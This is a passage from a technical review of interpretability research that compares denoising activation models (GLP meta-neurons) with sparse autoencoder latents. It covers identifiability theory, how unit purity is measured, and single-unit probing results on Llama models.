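The gradient of the log density points towards more probable vectors, and knowing it everywhere determines the density. So a network that denoises perfectly at every noise level fully describes the distribution. But two networks with the same outputs have the same loss, even if their hidden units work differently.

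### Rotations that the data cannot detect

Factor analysis, a classical density model, has this problem in its simplest form. It assumes that

$$x = Wz + \varepsilon, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Psi),$$

where $\Psi$ is diagonal. The data are then Gaussian with covariance $WW^T + \Psi$. For any rotation $Q$,

$$(WQ)(WQ)^T = WQQ^TW^T = WW^T.$$

A mean and a covariance determine a Gaussian completely, so $W$ and $WQ$ give every possible data set exactly the same likelihood.

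For example, let the first factor move only the first coordinate, by 2 per unit, and the second factor move only the second coordinate, by 1. Rotating the factors by 45 degrees makes each one move both coordinates, by (1.41, 0.71) and (−1.41, 0.71). In both cases, the covariance from the factors is 4 and 1 on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. *From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fits mixtures of such models to language model activations and concludes that the data identify the subspace but not the individual axes. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the intuitive reason that a covariance matrix for $n$ variables has only about $n^2/2$ distinct entries, too few to fix the $n^2$ entries of $W$.

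Flow matching has the same problem when the data are Gaussian. *Faster Inference of Flow-Based Generative Models via Improved Data-Noise Coupling* (2026) derives the best velocity when both the data and the noise are standard Gaussians. In the present notation it is

$$u^*(z,t) = \frac{2t-1}{(1-t)^2+t^2}\; z,$$

which is just a multiple of the input. Every direction gets the same treatment, so a network that fits this distribution perfectly has no reason to single out any of them.

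Real activations are not Gaussian, and in linear models that is enough to fix the axes. Independent component analysis assumes that an invertible matrix mixes independent, non-Gaussian sources. Mathematicians have known since the 1950s that, under these assumptions, the data determine the sources up to their order and scale. This is roughly because of the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables is usually closer to Gaussian than the variables themselves, so the least Gaussian projections of the data are the sources. The sources can be sparse, but sources spread evenly over an interval also work. A likelihood objective can therefore fix the axes without sparsity, provided that the model is linear and its other assumptions hold.

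### The non-identifiability theorems

The guarantee disappears when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Darmois published a counterexample in 1952, as Hyvärinen and colleagues recount. For data with two coordinates, the construction keeps the first and replaces the second with its percentile among points that have the same first coordinate. This percentile is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the first coordinate is, so the two new variables are independent, and together they still determine the data. The choice of the first coordinate is arbitrary, and starting from a smooth mixture of both instead gives another pair of independent variables.

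*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) describes the version for more dimensions, in which reordering the coordinates alone gives a different solution. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* (1998) that there are always infinitely many solutions when the mixing functions are unrestricted. Assuming non-Gaussian sources doesn't help, because a further transformation can give each recovered variable any distribution.

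Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a similar result for *disentanglement*, the attempt to learn a representation in which each variable follows one underlying factor of the data. Any two or more independent factors with a density can be transformed in infinitely many ways that make every new variable depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. A model built on the transformed factors generates the same distribution of data as the original.

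One such scrambling starts with two independent factors, both uniform between 0 and 1. It converts each to the Gaussian value at the same percentile, rotates the pair by 45 degrees, and converts back to percentiles. The values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0), then (0.91, 0.91), then (0.82, 0.82). The new factors are also independent and uniform, so no amount of data can reveal which pair is the original.

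Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven image data sets, using six methods. These models maximize a bound on the likelihood, with extra terms meant to encourage disentanglement. The random seed and the settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels for the true factors. This is decent evidence that the theorem describes a practical problem, although the models had only ten latent variables and the images were mostly synthetic.

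Both theorems assume that the family of possible models is unrestricted, that the latent variables are independent, and that the data come as separate samples with no useful order. Locatello and colleagues expect their result to extend to dependent latent variables. Relaxing these assumptions can restore identifiability. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that use time series, where the sources must be independent across time lags as well as at each moment. Text has an order too, but the GLP can't use it because it models each token's activation separately. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) gets identifiability from sparsity conditions, without time structure or other side information. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that some models may naturally converge to the disentangled solution, which the theorem does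 not rule out.

### Latent variables and hidden units

A latent variable in these theorems is an input to the process that generates the data. In a GLP, these are the coordinates of the noise from which it generates an activation, and nobody expects those to represent concepts. A meta-neuron is instead an intermediate result in calculating a velocity. Nothing requires it to be independent of the other meta-neurons, and the largest GLP for Llama1B has 96 of them for every dimension of the activation. The theorems therefore allow meta-neurons to be pure, but matching the distribution wouldn't be enough to explain it, and something about the network or its training would also have to contribute.

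The known results are much more favorable for hidden units, where the corresponding question is how many different networks compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) builds on a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992 for networks with one hidden layer of units that use tanh, an S-shaped function ranging from −1 to 1. By this theorem, if two such networks compute the same function and neither has redundant units, their hidden units are identical except for order and sign, so one network's units cannot be a rotated mixture of the other's.

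Rotating the inputs to tanh units gives a different result from rotating their outputs, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. Suppose the inputs to two units are (2, 0). Their outputs are (0.96, 0), and rotating these by 45 degrees gives (0.68, 0.68). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 1.41), and the outputs are then (0.89, 0.89). The weights that follow can't undo this change. Factor analysis applies no nonlinearity to the factors, so they can rotate freely.

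This theorem does not apply directly to the GLP. Redundant units are less constrained, since a network can split one unit into several copies or add units that cancel out. Other researchers have extended Sussmann's theorem to deeper networks and other nonlinearities, but it does not carry over unchanged to the GLP's gated units. For example, because $\mathrm{SiLU}(a) - \mathrm{SiLU}(-a) = a$, a network can compute the product $ab$ with a pair of units gated by $a$ and $-a$, or with a different pair gated by $b$ and $-b$. The theorem also requires networks to have exactly the same output, whereas a trained GLP only approximates the best velocity, and networks with nearly the same output can have quite different units.

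Even in the ideal case, the theorem shows only that the function determines the units. Each unit could still respond to several concepts. Whether it does depends on the function, so we need to know which function the best denoiser computes.

### What a denoiser has to infer

Suppose an activation is a single number that is either +1 or −1, with equal odds. After mixing with noise, $z$ comes from a Gaussian with standard deviation $t$, centered at $1-t$ or at $-(1-t)$. Bayes' rule gives the odds of +1 over −1 as the ratio of the two densities:

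$$\frac{P(+1 \mid z)}{P(-1 \mid z)} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2(1-t)z}{t^2}\right).$$

The expected clean value is the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1, which simplifies to

$$\mathbb{E}[z_0 \mid z] = \tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-t)\,z}{t^2}\right).$$

At $t=0.5$ and $z=0.5$, the expression inside the tanh is 1. The expected clean value is 0.76, the probability of +1 is 0.88, and the best velocity is $(0.5-0.76)/0.5 = -0.52$. If +1 means "about baseball" and −1 means "not about baseball", a network that predicts this velocity has also computed the probability that the text is about baseball. For clustered data this is provably required, because $z$, $t$ and the best velocity together determine the probability.

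The noise level $t$ multiplies $z$ by $(1-t)/t^2$. This factor is 90 at $t=0.1$, which makes the curve almost a step, and 0.31 at $t=0.8$, which makes it nearly flat. The GLP's design suits this because $t$ rescales the input to each gate.

Concepts are usually rare, which adds a constant inside the tanh. If +1 has probability $p$, the expected value becomes

$$\tanh\!\left(\frac{(1-t)\,z}{t^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

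With $p = 0.01$, the same observation of 0.5 gives a probability of only 0.07 instead of 0.88. The estimate stays near "absent" unless the evidence is strong. A unit that tracks a rare concept would therefore stay at one value most of the time, much like an SAE latent, even without a sparsity penalty. *Phase-aware Training Schedule Simplifies Learning in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2024) explains that the small network Cui and colleagues analyzed can't learn two clusters of unequal size because it lacks the constant term.

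The same calculation works for any finite set of training activations $x_1, \dots, x_n$. *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching* (2025) gives the best velocity as a weighted average, which in the present notation is

$$u^*(z,t) = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{z - x_i}{t}, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(1-t)x_i\rVert^2}{2t^2}\right).$$

Each weight is the probability that $z$ came from that training activation. If activations form clusters, adding up the weights within a cluster gives the probability that $z$ came from that cluster. But a network that reached this optimum would have memorized its training data, and its units could be a lookup table with no concepts in it. The largest GLP for Llama1B has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on a billion activations of 2,048 numbers each, so it can't store them all. The argument that it learns clusters therefore depends on the network being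 too small or too smooth to reach the optimum on its training set. This assumption about how networks generalize is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the loss.

### When one unit is the best solution

In one dimension there is only one direction to read, so the example above can't tell us whether a network would choose the right one. Shah, Chen and Klivans (2023), in *Learning Mixtures of Gaussians Using the DDPM Objective*, study the version with many dimensions, where the data form two round Gaussian clusters centered at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Up to scaling, the best noise prediction is

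$$\tanh(\mu_t^T x)\,\mu_t - x,$$

where $\mu_t$ is $\mu$ shrunk by the noise schedule. This is exactly a neural network with one hidden unit and a connection that passes the input straight to the output. The hidden unit reads the direction that separates the clusters.

They also prove that gradient descent finds this direction from a random start. At high noise, each training step resembles power iteration, a standard method for finding the main direction of a matrix. At low noise, it resembles expectation-maximization, which alternates between assigning points to clusters and moving the centers. For more than two clusters, the proof requires that the true centers be far enough apart and that training start near them. Cui and colleagues analyze a similar one-unit network trained on a limited number of examples. Its squared error in locating the cluster center falls in inverse proportion to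 the number of examples, which is the best possible rate. Their derivation uses a heuristic method from statistical physics, and its predictions agree well with simulations.

Both teams gave their network a single hidden unit, so neither result shows that a wide network would put the cluster in one unit. Shah and colleagues' formula and Sussmann's theorem together give a result for any width in the two-cluster case. Suppose a network with one layer of tanh units and a direct connection from input to output computes the best prediction exactly. Then, apart from units that cancel out or add a constant, every hidden unit must respond only to the input's component along $\mu$, though several units may be copies of one another.

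The result extends to several concepts if they are independent and their directions are perpendicular. Suppose two concepts can each be +1 or −1, so that activations lie at the four corners of a square, (±1, ±1), equally often. The probabilities separate, and the best estimate of the clean activation is

$$\left(\tanh\frac{(1-t)z_1}{t^2},\; \tanh\frac{(1-t)z_2}{t^2}\right).$$

This needs one unit per concept, and by the same theorem, units that read the diagonals can't replace them. As with two concepts that always appear together, an L1 penalty on a signed code is lower on the diagonal axes, because each corner then needs only one nonzero entry. So in this example the denoising objective finds the concepts, while the sparsity penalty favors mixtures of them. The example is deliberately unfavorable to sparsity, since neither concept is ever inactive.

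When two concepts are correlated, the denoiser's best estimate of one uses evidence about the other, so a unit that computes this estimate will respond to both. If the concepts in the four-corner example agree 90% of the time, then at $t=0.5$ and $z_1 = 0.5$ the probability that the first concept is +1 is 0.97 when $z_2 = 0.5$ and 0.64 when $z_2 = -0.5$. With independent concepts, it is 0.88 for both values of $z_2$. The unit may still predict the first concept very well, so a high prediction score would not prove that it responds to only that concept. Overlapping directions have a similar effect even when the concepts are independent, because part of the evidence for one is also evidence for the other. Superposition implies that real activations contain many overlapping directions.

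### Noise, width and the remaining conjecture

There is no proof that concepts in realistic activations end up in single units, but there are some reasons to expect it. One comes from older image denoisers, which, as Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain, first transform the noisy image into coordinates where the image is concentrated in a few large values and the noise is spread evenly, then suppress the small values. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, a signal of 4 in one coordinate clearly stands out. The same signal spread evenly over 16 coordinates has a size of 1 in each, and thresholding each coordinate separately would remove most of it.

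The GLP's gates also act on separate numbers, so a similar argument applies to the directions they read. A gate aligned with a concept of size 4 receives a signal of 4 against noise of 1. A gate halfway between that concept and a perpendicular one receives a signal of only 2.8 against the same noise, plus interference from the other concept. This should favor gates that each read one concept. It is a weaker reason to expect only one gate per concept, because the noise enters at the GLP's input and the hidden units add none of their own. Later layers can therefore combine many weak units without losing anything, and sixteen aligned gates work as well as one.

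Each GLP block has four hidden units for every dimension of the activation, so fewer concepts have to share a unit. But a wider layer also has more room for duplicate units and for codes that spread one concept across several units.

The best direct evidence that denoising alone can produce selective units comes from images. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a UNet, a convolutional network common in image diffusion models, to denoise ImageNet pictures with no sparsity penalty. They averaged each channel over the image and measured sparsity with the participation ratio,

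$$\mathrm{PR}(a) = \frac{\lVert a\rVert_1^2}{d\,\lVert a\rVert_2^2},$$

which is 1 when all $d$ channels are equally active and $1/d$ when only one is. The code became less sparse as it passed through the early blocks and more sparse in the middle and later blocks, where they think the network removes the noise.

The 512 channels in the middle block fell into two groups. Some responded to most images, and others to only a few, such as images of dog faces or a bird on a branch. This supports the idea that sparsity can emerge from denoising, but it only partly supports single-concept units, because many channels were unselective. When the researchers clustered images by their channel values, the clusters only partially matched object categories. The network also used ReLUs, which easily produce exact zeros, and it was not compared with a matching network trained without noise, so the sparsity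 may not be due entirely to the denoising objective.

Luo and colleagues showed that the GLP can infer a good deal about a language model's clean activations from noisy ones. They mixed Llama8B activations half and half with noise, denoised them with the GLP in 20 steps, and put the results back into the language model. This raised the model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for SAE reconstructions of clean activations. The measurement depends only on the GLP's output, so it can't show whether the GLP uses one unit per concept.

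### Is flow matching a likelihood objective?

Flow matching is only loosely a likelihood objective. The loss is a squared error on velocities, and training never computes the probability of an activation. *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which uses flow matching to model a compressed representation of text, explicitly defines its model by its density but trains the velocity field instead. To get a probability from such a model, one follows a data point along the velocity field from $t=0$ to $t=1$, adds up how much the field expands or contracts space along the way, and combines the total with the Gaussian density at the end point.

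A denoising loss closely related to the GLP's gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood if it weights the noise levels appropriately, according to a 2021 result of Song and colleagues cited in *Incorporating Inductive Biases to Energy-based Generative Models* (Li and Liu, 2025). For the GLP's mixing rule, the appropriate weight on the squared velocity error works out to $(1-t)/t$, which is 9 at $t=0.1$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0.11 at $t=0.9$. Luo and colleagues draw $t$ uniformly and give every noise level the same weight. Compared with the likelihood bound, their loss puts less emphasis on fine detail, which matters at low noise, and more on the broad structure that survives heavy noise. This might help the GLP learn concepts, if concepts correspond to broad clusters, but nobody seems to have tested it by changing the weights.

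With unlimited data and a perfect network, the difference disappears because the same velocity field is best at every noise level, however the loss weights those levels. The case against single-concept units is unaffected, since neither loss depends on how the hidden units arrange the calculation. The case for them is more sensitive to the distinction because it depends on the network having to estimate the clean activation from a noisy one, and on its doing so through nonlinearities that act on each unit separately. Factor analysis can maximize the exact likelihood without doing either. A mixture of factor analyzers is designed to compute the probability of each cluster, but the axes within each cluster can still rotate freely.

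## How the purity of a unit is measured

Theory doesn't settle whether either objective puts concepts into single units, so researchers have to measure it. They usually start with a concept. For example, they collect texts with and without baseball and look for a unit that separates the two groups. Finding one shows that the unit tracks baseball. Monosemanticity also requires that the unit track nothing else, and single-unit probes like this one are much weaker evidence of that.

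### What a high AUC leaves out

Suppose a concept appears on 0.1% of tokens, and a unit fires on 95% of those tokens and on 1% of the rest. When a unit is either on or off, its AUC is the average of two shares: the positive examples it fires on, and the negative examples it stays off for. Here

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{0.95 + 0.99}{2} = 0.97 .$$

A unit can have a nearly perfect AUC even when most of its firings are on tokens without the concept. Suppose 1,000 of a million tokens contain the concept, and the unit fires on 950 of those and on 9,990 of the others. The AUC, computed from whether the unit fires, is 0.97, but only about 9% of the firings are on the concept. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on how rare the concept is. If the unit fired on 0.01% of the other tokens instead of 1%, about 90% of its firings would be on the concept, yet the AUC would rise only to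 0.975.

A pure unit can also have a mediocre AUC. A latent that fires on half of a concept's examples and on nothing else scores 0.75. Splitting and absorption both produce latents roughly like this, so an SAE can score lower in a single-unit comparison than a method whose units are less pure.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, report *precision*, the share of a unit's firings that are on the concept, and *recall*, the share of the concept's examples on which the unit fires. The unit in the example has a precision of 9% and a recall of 95%. Low precision with high recall can mean that a unit mixes unrelated concepts or that it represents one broader concept, as a clean "sport" unit would in a test for baseball. Distinguishing the two requires examining the unit's other firings. High precision with low recall suggests a narrower concept, such as French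 nouns in a test for French. Gurnee and colleagues probed seven language models for more than 100 concepts and found neurons that seemed dedicated to, for example, Python code, but they thought their methods could not support conclusive statements about monosemanticity.

The score also depends on the negative examples. If a test for politicians uses only people's names, a unit for all political content will pass it. If the negatives are random tokens, a unit for people in general will pass, because few random tokens refer to people who aren't politicians.

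Researchers also have no agreed list of concepts to test against. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes a second SAE trained on the decoder directions of a first SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE rebuilt each direction from about four smaller parts on average. For instance, a latent for "blue square" could break down into "blue" and "square". Whether that latent is pure depends on whether a blue square counts as one concept or two.

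### Choosing the best unit from a large pool

Single-unit probing reports the best unit for each concept, and with enough candidates, even random noise will contain a unit that looks good. With $m$ positive and $n$ negative examples, the AUC of a noise unit averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12\,mn}},$$

which is 0.041 for 100 of each. The best of 16,384 independent noise units will typically be about 4.0 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 196,608 about 4.5. These are the numbers of SAE latents and meta-neurons that Luo and colleagues had for Llama1B. The winners would have AUCs of about 0.66 and 0.69 on the data used to select them. With 1,000 examples of each kind, the figures fall to 0.55 and 0.56.

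Testing the top-scoring unit on new examples removes this inflation, since a noise unit then scores 0.5 on average. Luo and colleagues choose each unit on validation data and report its score on separate test data.

A larger pool still has a real advantage, because it is more likely to contain a unit that tracks the concept. Suppose the units' true AUCs follow a bell curve around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 16,384 units would then have a true AUC of about 0.70 and the best of 196,608 about 0.73, and more test data would not remove this difference. The difference of about 0.03 is small compared with the 0.14 gap between the SAE and the GLP on Llama1B. The real scores may not follow a bell curve, though, and many units overlap, which makes the effective pool smaller. Luo and colleagues see no clear relationship between pool size and score across their methods. Repeating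 the comparison with 16,384 randomly drawn meta-neurons would be a more direct check.

Large pools cause a related problem when researchers report every unit that seems related to a concept. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addresses this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of the latents that keep their correlations with one another but have no connection of their own to the label. A latent counts as a discovery only if a classifier relies on it clearly more than on its copy. In a test on movie-review sentiment, 129 of the 512 most active latents in a small language model's SAE met this standard, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

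Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which seems too strong. The method tests whether a latent adds information beyond the other latents, so it can reject one that tracks sentiment but carries the same information as others. The guarantee also requires accurate copies of the latents. Enkhbayar draws these copies from a Gaussian model, but SAE latents are far from Gaussian because they are zero most of the time.

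### Probes on several units

A low single-unit score can mean that an activation model lost the concept or that it spread the concept over several units. To distinguish these, Gurnee and colleagues limit a probe to $k$ units and vary $k$. If the score is high at $k=1$, the concept is concentrated in one unit. If it is low at $k=1$ but high at $k=20$, the concept is present but spread over several units. Finding the best set of $k$ units is computationally hard in general, so most researchers rank the units individually and take the top ones. This can miss units that are useful only in combination.

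Hinjos and Urcelay use joint probes on up to 20 SAE latents to check whether the best meta-neuron for a protein concept contains information that the SAE lacks. Judging which objective produces single-concept units, however, depends on how concentrated a concept's information is in individual units. Joint probes also start from a chosen concept, so they can't show what else the units respond to.

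### Automated descriptions

A test of whether a unit tracks only one concept has to start from the unit. In the most common method, a language model writes a short description of the texts that activate the unit most, and another model uses the description to predict which texts in a new set will activate it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) bases the description on up to 15 strongly activating passages and tests it on 50 passages that activate the unit at various strengths and 50 that don't.

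If a unit responds to two unrelated concepts equally often and the description covers only one, the second model will miss about 25 of the 50 activating passages, for an accuracy of 0.75. The method therefore penalizes mixed units, but it can miss them if the description names both concepts, since "baseball or tax law" predicts a mixed unit's firings well. Strong examples alone are even less informative. Luo and colleagues show the three strongest examples out of a million tokens for a few of their meta-neurons, whereas the unit in the AUC example would fire almost 11,000 times in that much text.

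Descriptions also tend to miss cases where a unit should activate but doesn't. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) proposes a check in which a language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a latent. The latent's *sensitivity* is the share of the new texts that activate it. Some latents with clear meanings had low sensitivity. The check tests recall without labels, and it should catch latents like the "starts with S" latent that stays off for "short", provided the new texts include the exceptions.

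### Monosemanticity scores

Other methods measure how similar a unit's activating inputs are to one another, without using a description. Pach and colleagues introduced a score of this kind for images. A separate pretrained encoder turns each image into a vector, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the vectors, with more weight on images that activate the unit strongly. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) builds on this score and averages it over all latents that are ever active.

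*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, 2026) shows that the monosemanticity score depends heavily on the encoder. The average cosine similarity between images is 0.07 in DINOv3 and 0.52 in CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. Scores were consistently higher with CLIP as the encoder, whichever model the SAE was trained on.

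Their alternative, the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, needs neither an encoder nor labels. It describes each input by the set of latents that are active on it, where "active" means above the latent's own average in the training data. The similarity of two inputs with active sets $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of shared active latents divided by the number active on either input. If latents 1, 2, 3 and 4 are active on one image and 1, 2, 5 and 6 on another, the similarity is 2/6, or 0.33. A latent's score is the average over up to 1,000 random pairs of inputs that activate it.

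For SAEs trained on DINOv3, where the encoder causes the least distortion, the correlation with the score of Pach and colleagues was above 0.75 in 16 of 18 settings. High-scoring latents also had visibly consistent images, while one low-scoring latent mixed islands with musical instruments. This is reasonable evidence that the score measures something relevant, but all the tests used images. Shared context also raises the score. Filus and Pokuciński expect a "bird wings" latent to score high because beaks and feathers usually appear alongside wings. By the same logic, a latent that responds only to red could score low, since red things appear in all sorts of pictures.

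The Tversky score would not compare SAEs and GLPs fairly. If two unrelated inputs each activate a random 1% of units, their expected similarity is about 0.005, but this rises to about 0.33 if they each activate half. Many meta-neurons may be above their average on any given input, so a GLP could score high just because its code is dense.

### Random networks as a control

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether automated descriptions score well only when the base network has learned something. They used Pythia models, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each:

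- the trained model
- a model with random weights throughout, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained weight matrix
- the same, but with the trained word embeddings kept
- the model as it was before any training
- a noise control, in which the trained model received a new random vector for every token, so that no word had a consistent embedding

They trained top-k SAEs on the residual stream of each version, using 100 million tokens and 32 active latents. Llama 3.1 70B then described 100 random latents from each SAE. In the test, Llama received texts with certain tokens marked and had to judge from the description whether those tokens activated the latent.

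In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored somewhat worse. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

In random networks, each latent's activity was mostly concentrated on one or a few distinct tokens, whereas in trained networks it spread over more of them in later layers. This helps explain the scores, because even a random network preserves information about which word it received, and a latent that fires only on "dog" is very easy to describe. Such a latent is also arguably monosemantic, so the experiment is good evidence that pure units can come from a network that has learned nothing, and fairly weak evidence that automated scores misjudge purity. Heap and colleagues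 stress that SAEs may still find more in trained networks than in random ones. The same control would be useful for a GLP, particularly on concepts that can be identified from a few words.

Korznikov and colleagues kept the base network trained and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, freezing either the encoder or the decoder directions at random values. In a third version, the decoder directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. This version scored 0.88 on automated descriptions, nearly matching the 0.90 of ordinary SAEs. But the limit is fairly loose, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can still reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it.

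The fully frozen versions are a better test. On single-latent probing, with an average of 225 active latents, accuracy was 0.70 for the ordinary SAE, 0.70 with a frozen decoder and 0.65 with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Testing on held-out data can't correct for this, because a random direction that happens to line up with a concept predicts it there too. The frozen encoder did much worse on automated descriptions, where only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7. So a single-unit probing score seems to depend less on what the units have learned than a description score does.

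When the data are synthetic, researchers know the true features and can compare them with the latents directly. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some features much more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained 71% of the variance, but the top-k SAE recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Reconstruction quality therefore did not indicate which SAE had recovered the most true features.

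### Whether the base network uses the concept

A unit can do well on all these tests and still track a concept that the base network doesn't use. This problem, called *faithfulness*, is potentially worse for deep activation models. Suppose an activation contains two independent signals, $a$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1, and the concept is that they agree. A meta-neuron with $a$ at its gate and $b$ as the other factor has a value of 0.73 or 0.27 when they agree and −0.73 or −0.27 when they don't, so its AUC is 1. An SAE latent, which thresholds a single projection, can fire on at most one of the two cases of agreement without also firing on a disagreement, so its AUC is at most 0.75. The meta-neuron gets the same score whether the base network computes the agreement in a later layer or never computes it.

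One way to measure purity is to change a unit and see how the base network's output changes. In the RAVEL test, researchers encode the token "Paris" with an SAE and replace some of its latents with values from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the language model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. Korznikov and colleagues found that ordinary SAEs scored about 0.72 to 0.74, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for SAEs with decoders frozen at random directions. RAVEL therefore separates learned from random directions better than single-latent probing does.

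A latent that predicts a concept well doesn't necessarily control it. Hinjos and Urcelay took the SAE latent that best detected zinc fingers, a structural motif in proteins, with an F1 score of 0.907. When they held it at a high value while a protein language model generated sequences, no zinc fingers appeared. The model may not use the latent to build the motif. However, the sequences did shift somewhat towards zinc-finger character, and a zinc finger requires matching residues far apart in the sequence, which are difficult to produce by editing each position separately.

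The same experiment is harder with a meta-neuron because it affects the activation only through the rest of the GLP, whereas an SAE latent has a decoder column that researchers can add to the activation. Hinjos and Urcelay suggest fixing a meta-neuron's value while the GLP denoises an activation, then passing the result to the base network, but leave this to future work.

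## Single-unit probing in Llama models

The main evidence that units trained without a sparsity rule can beat SAE latents is a comparison by Luo and colleagues on Llama1B and Llama8B. They used 113 yes-or-no tasks from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether SAEs help with probing. The tasks include determining whether a sentence contains a phrase such as "living room", whether a headline made the front page, which sport an athlete plays, whether a tweet is happy, and whether one sentence follows from another. The prompts are between 5 and 1,024 tokens long, and the probe uses only the activation at the last token.

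Luo and colleagues compared four kinds of unit: SAE latents, meta-neurons, the coordinates of the layer's output (the activation that both the SAE and the GLP take as input), and the neurons of the MLP just before it. For each task, they ranked the units of each kind by how much their average value differed between positive and negative training examples, and kept the top 512. They fitted a separate logistic regression to each of these, chose the unit with the best AUC on validation data, and scored it on test data. For the layer output and the MLP neurons, they also fitted every unit instead of the top 512, and the average AUCs did not change. They then repeated the test with probes that could use all the units of one kind at once.

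| Units | Llama1B, best unit | Llama1B, all units | Llama8B, best unit | Llama8B, all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.85 (0.82–0.87) | 0.76 (0.73–0.79) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) |
| Layer output | 0.77 (0.74–0.80) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.77 (0.74–0.79) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) |
| MLP neurons | 0.79 (0.77–0.82) | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) | 0.82 (0.80–0.85) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) |
| Meta-neurons | 0.84 (0.81–0.87) | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) | 0.87 (0.84–0.89) | 0.94 (0.92–0.96) |

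The numbers are average test AUCs with 95% bootstrap intervals. With a single unit, the GLP leads the SAE by 0.14 on Llama1B and 0.11 on Llama8B, and the intervals are far apart. Its lead over the MLP neurons is 0.05 on both models, and those intervals overlap slightly. All methods used the same tasks, so an interval for the difference would probably be narrower than the overlap suggests. However, the 113 tasks are not all independent, because 21 of them test for a two-word phrase and others come in families, such as three kinds of cancer.

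Luo and colleagues also point out that the meta-neurons for Llama1B score higher (0.84) than the neurons of the larger Llama8B (0.82). They suggest that training a GLP could be an alternative to training a bigger language model for getting readable units, but a difference of 0.02 is weak support for this.

### Lost information and scattered information

When the probe can use every unit, the SAE's AUC is still lower than the GLP's, by 0.07 on Llama1B and 0.04 on Llama8B. These gaps are between a third and a half of the single-unit gaps. AUC differences aren't strictly additive, so this split is rough, but part of the SAE's deficit seems unrelated to how it distributes concepts over its latents. The most likely reason is that the SAE has to describe each activation with a few active latents and loses whatever they can't express. Many latents may also fire too rarely in the training examples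 for a probe to learn how to weight them. Having many units doesn't explain the deficit, since the GLP for Llama1B has 12 times as many as the SAE and its all-unit probes match those on the layer output.

The rest of the deficit reflects how much each representation concentrates a concept in one unit. Going from all units to the best one lowers the probing score by 0.08 on Llama1B and 0.07 on Llama8B for the GLP, by 0.15 and 0.14 for the SAE, and by 0.15 and 0.17 for the layer output. By this measure, SAE latents concentrate these concepts hardly better than the raw coordinates of the residual stream, which are not expected to correspond to concepts.

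A logistic regression on all units of the layer output reads a single direction and scores 0.92 on the average Llama1B task, well above the best meta-neuron. An SAE latent also reads a single direction, so it could have come close to 0.92 if training had given it the right direction and a low enough threshold. An inability to compute nonlinear functions therefore doesn't explain the SAE's deficit on these tasks. Depth could still help a network find good directions when it is trained without labels, as the activation models were and the logistic regression was not.

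### Why SAE latents score poorly

Kantamneni and colleagues had already found SAEs disappointing for probing. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. They expected SAE latents to help most when training examples are scarce, unbalanced or mislabeled, or when test examples differ from training examples, because a probe that starts from meaningful units should need less data.

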